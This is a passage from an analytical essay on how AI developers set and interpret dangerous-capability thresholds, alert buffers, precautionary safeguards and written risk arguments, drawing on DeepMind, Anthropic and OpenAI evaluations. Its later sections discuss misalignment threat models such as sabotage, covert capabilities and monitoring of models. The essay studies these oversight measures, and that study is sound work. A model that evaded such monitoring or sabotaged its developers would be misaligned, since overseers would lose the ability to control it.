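The argument holds for present use, but it doesn't show that the next model, or the same model after six months of practice, won't make a large difference. The definition of the level has also shifted from what a model could do to what it has already done. In version 1.0, a model reached the first research level if it "could" significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of progress in algorithms. In version 2.0, the wording was "can or has been used", and the example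 was a doubling. Since version 3.0, a model reaches the level only if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result.

Under the current wording, no company could find that a model had reached this level until the acceleration was under way, so any earlier warning has to come from the alert threshold. For Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people several hours each, and compared the models' results with human reference solutions. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27, where 1 matches the human solution. On one task, shortening the running time of a training script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. DeepMind still placed it below the alert threshold. That finding may well be right, since beating the reference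 solutions on a handful of short tasks is much less than doing a research team's job. But DeepMind didn't publish the threshold, so readers can't tell whether 1.27 is just under it or far below it.

### What happened when Gemini models set off alerts

DeepMind's alerts have gone off in two areas, cyberattacks and weapons.

| Model | Cyberattack alert | Weapons alert | DeepMind's finding on the critical levels |
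|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Reached | Reached | Cyber not reached; weapons undecided at release, later not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Reached | Not reached, under a new definition | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The weapons alert is the best example of the design working as intended. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that the company ran a full set of tests because the model differed so much from earlier ones. The model's knowledge of some stages of some weapons scenarios was enough to set off the alert. Before DeepMind could tell whether the model had reached the critical level, it released the model with extra safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse and closing abusive accounts, and with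 an internal safety case that these dealt with the risks it had identified. DeepMind's security already met the standard for the critical level. Later analysis found that the model had not reached that level. The false alarm made extra work for DeepMind and may have led to some refused questions from legitimate scientists, but a late alarm could have done much more harm.

The cyber alert has been less informative. After Gemini 2.5 Pro first set it off, DeepMind put safeguards in place and began testing more often. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the next results, including those from twelve hard challenges that each covered a single step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Testers gave the model 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six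 of the twelve, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven, two of them by an unintended shortcut that made the task slightly easier.

That was close to a perfect score, and if those had been the only tests, DeepMind would have struggled to argue that the model was still below the critical level. But DeepMind had expected the old challenges to become too easy and had prepared thirteen new ones with an outside partner. These simulate whole attacks, in which the model has to break in, map the network and then break in again further inside. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. DeepMind concluded that the model had set off the alert without reaching the critical level, and kept the safeguards.

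Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro was even better at cyber tasks, set off the same alert and was again below the critical level. The alert had now gone off for every model in the table. It had been useful in prompting DeepMind to add safeguards and test more, but after that it no longer helped to tell which models were about to reach the critical level.

### Anthropic's intervals and its 30 per cent

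Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed time for testing. Besides tests every three months, version 1 called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer, wider than the fourfold interval, so that training could safely continue during the tests. DeepMind's first version set a sixfold interval and required the buffer only to match it, so it did not guarantee this extra room. Anthropic also defined ASL-3 to include models that could gain one of the listed abilities through further training costing less than 1% of the original run, as well as models that already had one.

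In May 2024, Anthropic published a numerical forecast of this kind. It reported that Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, had not passed any of the company's warning lines. It estimated that, with three more months of better elicitation, the model would have about a 30% chance of passing the line for autonomous behaviour, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks.

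A commenter asked what percentage should count as a pass, which the policy didn't specify. The warning lines were set below the dangerous abilities, so a 30% chance of passing one meant a much lower chance of catastrophe. But the estimate covered three months, the longest the policy allowed between tests, so the model might well pass a warning line by the next round. The chance that it would pass at least one of the three lines was between 30% and 65%, depending on how correlated the gains were. If they were independent, it was 53%. A company could use the same estimate to report either that its model had passed none of the three lines or that it would probably pass at least one by the summer.

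The formula for the alert threshold uses a single value of r, but r is an estimate with a range, and each value in the range gives a different alert threshold. If a company uses its middle estimate, then about half the time a model just below the alert threshold will cross the capability threshold before the safeguards are ready. A more cautious company picks a higher r and accepts more false alarms. The right probability at which to act depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, which testing can't determine.

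Version 2, from October 2024, kept the fourfold interval for effective compute but lengthened the other interval to six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic measured this progress in calendar time because it had no better measure, and explained that the three-month schedule had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The longer interval is reasonable if better tests reduce the elicitation gap, but it gives less warning unless the alert threshold is lowered. In the invented example, moving from three months between tests to six lowers the threshold from 45 to 36.

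The new version also required staff to forecast informally, as a regular part of the assessment, how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the results before the next full round. Anthropic didn't say what likelihood would be too high, so the commenter's question stayed open until the company moved away from this design in version 3.

### When an alert moves the line

Under version 3.1, DeepMind's plan for responding to an alert "may include updating the alert threshold" to keep the buffer the right size, provided that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Earlier versions also let the company adjust the threshold, but the stated reason was progress so fast that the buffer had become too small, which would call for a more sensitive alert. The new clause lets the company make the alert less sensitive just after a model has triggered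 it.

A critic could fairly say that an alert threshold isn't much of a commitment if DeepMind can loosen it whenever a model reaches it. The decision comes up just when the company has a new model it wants to release. The people who judge that the model is "distant" from the critical level work for the company, and they don't have to publish the old threshold or the new one. The GovAI reviewer's broader complaint also applies here, since DeepMind may involve outside experts "as needed" but hasn't said when it would do so or what they would see.

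DeepMind's stated reason for moving the alert threshold is still a good one. The cyber alert went off for one model after another while the company kept finding that the critical level was some way off, and people start to ignore alerts like that. If the old challenges were too easy, the right response is to replace them with harder ones and set a new alert threshold. If DeepMind could never move the threshold, it would be stuck with its first guess about a test it had hardly used.

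The formula helps to separate good reasons for raising an alert threshold from bad ones. Progress may have turned out slower than expected, so r is smaller. The company may have decided to test more often, which reduces D. Or it may have built the safeguards in response to the alert, in which case L is close to zero and the buffer can shrink, raising the threshold from 45 to 51 in the example. A company with one of these reasons could say which it was and set the new threshold before testing the next model. The clause doesn't require either step, so an outsider can't tell whether the company raised the threshold for a good reason or for its own convenience.

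DeepMind has also changed the critical level itself, which has the same effect as changing the alert. In August 2025, the weapons level required that a model could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. In September, version 3.0 instead required that the model's help result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had, although it was no weaker on the published biology tests. It did notably better at planning gene-cloning experiments and about the same at troubleshooting virology protocols. DeepMind calls the new version of the level "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and it kept its safeguards on as a precaution.

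One proposal for making warnings harder to reset is to track precursor capabilities, the partial skills that a dangerous ability depends on. A company would name them in advance and state what it must do when a model has each one. Because precursors are present abilities, outsiders could check for them, and the company couldn't remove the warning by revising its estimate of r.

DeepMind's two sets of cyber challenges come close to testing this idea. Gemini 3 Pro could do nearly all of the single steps but none of the whole attacks. In that case the precursors arrived first, contrary to Barnett and Thiergart's worry that the milder ability might appear together with the dangerous one. But this is one model in one area, and the order of arrival doesn't show how much time separates the two abilities. A company that has seen a model master the single steps still has to estimate how many months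 it has before a model can combine them.

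## The view that safeguards are due once a capability cannot be ruled out

A company can test its model carefully and still not know whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. On a third view of what levels mean, the company should then apply the safeguards and keep them on until it can show that the model lacks the ability. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model gets the same safeguards as one that certainly has the ability.

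In the invented example, the model scored 52 with the best elicitation available, and the threshold is 60. Suppose the testers trust that score only to within 10 points, so the true score could be anywhere from 42 to 62. A company that reports its best estimate of present ability would announce "not reached". A company that has to rule the ability out couldn't do so, because the true score could be above 60. It would need better tests, which might narrow the range to between 48 and 56.

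If safeguards are required only once an ability is proven, a weak test that finds nothing lets a company release the model without them. Requiring safeguards until the company proves the ability is absent takes away this advantage, because a weak test leaves too much uncertainty to rule the ability out. The company can still influence the outcome, though, because it decides how low a score has to be to count as proof of absence.

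A developer that says it cannot rule out a capability is expressing uncertainty about the model as it is today. Similarly, a doctor who can't rule out a fracture is unsure whether the bone is already broken. More testing of the same model could settle the question, whereas a forecast about the next model can't be checked until that model exists. OpenAI has made both kinds of statement about cybersecurity. In November 2025, it wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the High level but that it expected models to cross it "in the near future", which is a forecast. Three months later, it wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had already reached that level.

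### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic made the first large decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It summarised its policy at the time as requiring stronger safeguards if models reached capability thresholds, or if the company had "not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was giving people with basic technical backgrounds help with weapons.

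Anthropic did start preparing the safeguards because of a forecast. It had found its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but expected that future models would soon be near it or past it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it therefore decided to have the ASL-3 safeguards ready for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, so that it would be prepared before they were required and could start learning how to run them. It later activated them because it was unsure about the capabilities of Opus 4 itself.

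That doubt came from mixed test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and others also had a model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the internet group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. The table gives the ratio of each model group's score to the internet group's, along with the results of four other tests.

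| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written weapons plan, compared with internet only | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concern above 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
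| Designing virus DNA that assembles and also evades screening | One complete success | None | None |

In the plan-writing trial, Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic decided it was too close to that limit to rule the ability out. That caution was reasonable because the groups were small and each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both averages were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits.

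Other evidence was just as mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some steps toward a weapon, but also found critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. An image-based virology test was no longer useful because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the average expert.

Anthropic concluded that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4, but not that the model had reached the threshold, and it called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. It did rule out the need for the next set of safeguards, ASL-4, whose threshold concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. Opus 4 was about as good as Sonnet 3.7 at computational biology and at questions about unusual biological engineering, and the experts who tested it thought it unlikely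 to help specialists much in developing new weapons. The policy required this second finding because a company that can't rule out one level has to check whether it can rule out the next.

Sonnet 4 stayed under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, although both of its virology scores were in the middle zone. Anthropic ruled the ability out on the evidence as a whole, including Deloitte's finding that the model performed much like its predecessor. Ruling out an ability is therefore also a judgement, and an outsider could reasonably have drawn the line between the two models elsewhere.

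The decision was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests. Anthropic explained that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But by the company's summary of the rule, the safeguards were required because it had not established that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found reliable ways around them. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

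### "Treated as High" at OpenAI

OpenAI took the same step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had decided "to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High. In August, it used nearly the same words for GPT-5's reasoning model.

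The biology label then became routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes that model, "like other recent models", as "being treated as High capability on biology". Its scores were still mixed. It beat the median expert's 22.1% on virology questions with images, but fell short of the 42% scored by the median expert with a doctorate on open-ended questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's scoring also puts some of the burden of proof on showing that a model lacks a capability. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that refusing doesn't make the model look less capable.

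GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws that attackers can exploit, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat it or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill, and earlier models had fallen short on at least one. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.2-Codex "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity", and later explained that the model lacked the necessary consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three thresholds. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

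OpenAI considers these results "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because the test networks had no active defenders and real networks are messier. The tests could therefore rule out High but not establish it. Establishing it would take other evidence, such as experts using the model to break into well-defended systems. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" and could not rule out that the model was "capable enough to reach the threshold".

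Later documents did not change "treated as" to "reached" for either High designation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) calls that model the first general-purpose one "to have implemented mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity", which describes the safeguards without stating whether the model has the capability. In its September announcement finding that Astra met the higher, Critical level, OpenAI still referred to February's launch as "the first model we treated as High capability".

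Public statements and news coverage almost immediately dropped the distinction between a confirmed capability and one that could not be ruled out. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to enable real harm. The system card published that day made neither claim. After the ChatGPT agent launch, Semafor's headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) likewise turned a doubt about what the model could do into a statement about its effect.

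### Anthropic's wording in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2 capabilities. "Treat" marks a precautionary designation for CB-1, but the conclusion about CB-2 is a finding, based on several weaknesses in Opus 5.5 that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

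Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Claude Fable 5.1, had gone further and judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic considered Opus 5.5 only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 in this area. It may simply have gone back to its usual wording for Opus 5.5, since it had also used "treat" for Claude Opus 5 in July, but readers who take the verbs literally would conclude that it was sure about Mythos 5.1 and unsure about a very similar model.

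The uncertainty has meanwhile moved to a higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the finding on CB-2 depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. If such studies can't keep up with new models, Anthropic will find it harder to rule out CB-2 as well.

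### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic said its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, because passing quick tests no longer settled whether they were dangerous. Resolving the ambiguity requires evidence closer to the real danger, which is slow and expensive to collect. Anthropic gave the example of an extensive laboratory trial it had supported. The results were still ambiguous, and the trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

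That description fits a trial published six days earlier, which was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no protocols and no help with the science.

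The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with access to the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

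The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A similar trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

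Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the group with the models, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and more people reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nonetheless rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

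This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer. It doesn't rule out that the models had reached Anthropic's threshold, which, according to the Frontier Model Forum, assumes attackers with funding and up to a year. The participants had only 39 half-days, and many used the models poorly (40% never uploaded a picture of their work). But a real attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one project, and the participants did not. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

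The results came out on 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session. By then, companies had released Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, neither of which the participants had used. Even if the study had ruled out the capability in the older models, it would not have ruled it out in the newer ones. As long as a convincing study takes longer than the gap between model releases, a company that keeps safeguards on until it can rule out the capability will rarely be able to remove them.

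### What outsiders lose

Outsiders can learn from a precautionary label that the company has doubts, but not how serious they are. A model with a 5% chance of having the ability and one with a 95% chance can both be "treated as" High. Critics also have little to disprove, since "we cannot rule it out" is a statement about the company's own knowledge. Checking the safeguards isn't much easier. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of that product's launch, argues that outsiders have practically no way to disprove a claim to meet OpenAI's High security standard.

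Zvi Mowshowitz thinks companies are using doubt to excuse poor tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he argues that if a model does extremely well on every test for a property, "either you should presume property [X] or you needed better tests". He agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not get the right answer for a later model. OpenAI can reply that its cyber tests could only rule the ability out. That is a fair reason not to presume the ability, but it concedes that OpenAI needed better tests, because a company that wants to find out whether a model is High needs a test that could show it.

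Outsiders learn even less from the label when a company decides on it in advance. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic expected in practice to treat future models as ASL-4 for autonomy. If every new model gets the label whatever its results, nobody can use it to tell the models apart. A company could answer much of this objection by publishing how likely it thinks the model is to have the ability. Anthropic published a similar estimate in 2024, for the chance that Claude 3 Opus would pass its warning lines.

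Uncertainty about whether a model has a dangerous capability is also a poor basis for persuading others to adopt safeguards. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could take the evidence to governments and competitors and ask them to act too. It wrote in February 2026 that its uncertainty had instead led to a "weak external case for taking multilateral action". A competitor can truthfully answer that nobody has shown the danger to be real, and leave its own model without the safeguards.

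### Acting without certainty

A company deciding whether to add safeguards to its own model needs less proof than it would take to convince a competitor. After the ChatGPT agent launch, Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for using the High classification without definitive evidence.

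The reasoning is the same as for insurance. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, H the harm that the safeguards would then be expected to prevent, and C what they cost. The safeguards are worth having if pH is greater than C, or in other words if

p > C/H

If the harm is a thousand times the cost of the safeguards, the company should act on any probability above 0.1%. Waiting until the probability is close to 1 makes sense only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm they prevent. "Cannot rule it out" roughly means that the probability is above some low limit.

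Safeguards do impose a burden, though, and part of it falls on legitimate scientists whose questions get blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. The company doesn't have to decide that the model poses no danger before it stops refusing harmless questions. More accurate safeguards lower C, which makes it reasonable to keep them on at a smaller p.

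C could be far larger at higher levels. Anthropic found that it could apply ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost, but warned that this might not be true of later levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If a company can't rule out an ability that calls for such protection, the precautionary rule requires safeguards that the company can't build alone. It would then have to hold the model back because of a doubt it may be unable to resolve.

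## The view that fixed levels should give way to a written argument about risk

The views so far agree that a model's level should decide which safeguards it gets, but differ over how to read the evidence. A fourth view is that a single yes-or-no answer is too little to base that decision on. When tests don't settle whether a model is above the threshold, the developer should write and publish its full case that the risk is acceptable, so that others can look for the weak step. The case might combine the model's limited abilities with safeguards, monitoring and security. It can still include the model's level as one fact among several.

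The formal version of such a document is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think rested on the safeguards, so the company could leave open whether the model had reached the critical level.

In a written argument, a developer can also state how long the conclusion holds and how much room it leaves for error. The invented model scored 52 with the best elicitation, against a threshold of 60, and was gaining 3 points a month as tools improved. "Not reached" was true at the time. A developer making the longer argument would write that the model is 8 points short, that better tools should close the gap in a little under three months, and that after that the release is safe only if the safeguards work. A critic who thinks that tools add 4 points a month could then reply that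 the gap will close in two months.

### Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic has moved a long way towards this view. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the whole earlier text. Anthropic had revised it four times by July, and the fourth revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

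Thresholds survived the rewrite as the first column of a table. There are four:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- standing in for the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to make new ones
- having enough access and capacity for subterfuge to commit serious sabotage
- automating research, above all AI research

The second column of the table sets out what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold regardless of its competitors' actions. The third column contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

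Under nearly all of those recommendations, the developer should "make a strong argument" about a particular danger. For known weapons, the developer has to argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Once AI can automate research, the argument also has to cover teams backed by the strongest states and the company's own insiders, up to the chief executive. A threshold used to select controls, but now it determines whom the argument must cover and how good it must be. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for protections it already runs, but it found that listing controls in advance for future abilities was "overly rigid".

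The sabotage threshold depends not only on a model's abilities but also on how heavily an organisation relies on it and what it can access, which is why Anthropic heads the column "capability or usage threshold". The same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company but not in a shop's customer service department.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the rewrite, one about evidence and one about competition. On evidence, it said that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It had already learned this from its earlier buffers, and admitted in its October 2024 review of its own compliance that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. On competition, it argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

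Only the argument about evidence concerns what a level means. A company could keep exact levels and drop its promise to stop at them, or keep the promise and make it depend on the quality of a written argument. Anthropic gave up some of its exact levels and some of its promise at the same time, so it's easy to blame the move to written arguments for a loss that came from dropping the promise.

### How long a Risk Report lasts

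Anthropic publishes its arguments in Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers the models that were public on a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. For every threat, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether the relevant threshold has been crossed, and explain why the benefits justify the risk.

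The policy also requires a part called "Looking forward", in which Anthropic outlines its plans for monitoring and reducing the risks over time. The strongest version of the view would also require Anthropic to say when it expects the argument to stop holding and how much worse things could get before it did, but the policy requires neither.

With a 30-day delay before publication and up to six months until the next Risk Report, readers can be relying on evidence that is seven months old. The invented developer releases its next model after five months. To address this gap, Anthropic must publish a separate off-cycle analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This requirement doesn't cover an old model that becomes more dangerous because outsiders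 have built a better scaffold for it, so that change (claim 3) can wait for the next regular Risk Report.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows what these arguments look like. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, builds its case from eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic's monitoring and restrictions would probably limit much of the rest. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". A reader who doubts the claim about covert capabilities can see how much the case then depends on the other seven, which would be impossible if Anthropic had reported only that a threshold was "not reached".

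### When the argument is that the model can't

An inability argument is a safety case that depends on the model lacking the dangerous ability. It is the simplest kind, and it takes the least work while a model is far below a threshold, because it needs no safeguards. Anthropic expects the first safety cases about sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations". It expects that as the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will add monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive.

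Inability arguments take little work because they don't require safeguards, but this leaves no safeguards in place if the model turns out to have the ability. The argument also has to stay true from the release until the company next revises it, even if better tools make the model more capable in the meantime (claim 3).

Let B be the best score that anyone can get from the model today. With r, D and T as in the formula for alert thresholds, except that D now runs to the next review, the inability argument holds for the whole period only if

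B + rD < T

If the threshold is 60, the model gains 3 points a month and Risk Reports are six months apart, the longest gap allowed, then B must be below 42. The invented model's 52 is too high, because the model would reach 70 before the next review. With a review every two months, it would reach 58, and the argument would just hold. If the weights are public, D has no natural end, because the company can't recall the copies.

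Moving from levels to arguments removes only the lead time from the earlier formula, so a company that does this still has to forecast r. If its inability argument doesn't mention improvements after release, the company has in effect assumed that r is zero. An argument based on safeguards depends less on that forecast, though attackers also get better at evading safeguards.

A company whose inability argument will soon stop holding can review the argument more often or narrow the model's stated use, for instance by not letting customers fine-tune it. It can also start work on safeguards while the argument still holds, so that they are running before it fails.

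### A threshold that a company can meet by expecting to

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed more than once in 2026. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That could mean either that researchers got twice as much done or that AI itself improved twice as fast. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic meant the improvement in AI.

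Version 3.4 has two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models have the present ability to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second concerns the pace of progress rather than a model's abilities. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress is likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

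Under the wording "observe or expect", a company meets the threshold if it has seen progress double or if it only expects progress to double. Even an observed doubling is partly an estimate, because nobody can measure how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. The July revision also excluded the case in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

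In Anthropic's example, doubling the overall rate of progress requires tripling the rate of progress on algorithms if computing power grows at its normal rate. Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

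Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the researchers behind those algorithms would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must be four to nine times as productive for discoveries to come two to three times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

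These numbers could easily be wrong by a large factor. But if they are roughly right, a company's researchers would notice an enormous change in their own work well before the overall pace doubled. The trend in capabilities, like OpenAI's lagging indicator, would show the doubling late, which is a good reason to take forecasts into account.

### From "not met" to "met" in three months

Anthropic found its earlier research threshold hard to apply even before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

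METR (2026) then reviewed the research section of the first Risk Report, from the same month. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said Anthropic had not shown this. METR found that a staff survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of information that had come out since, including METR's own tests of the model. It also asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

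The August Risk Report, with a coverage date of 15 July, still found that the threshold had not been met. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

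METR, which saw the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

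The best evidence for the fourth view is that nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A fixed threshold of 2 requires a yes-or-no answer that the data can't support, whereas "about 2, probably rising, and here is why we think the risk is still low" gives readers nearly everything they need.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner traced how its wording changed from one document to the next.

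| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Threshold not met as of 15 July |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
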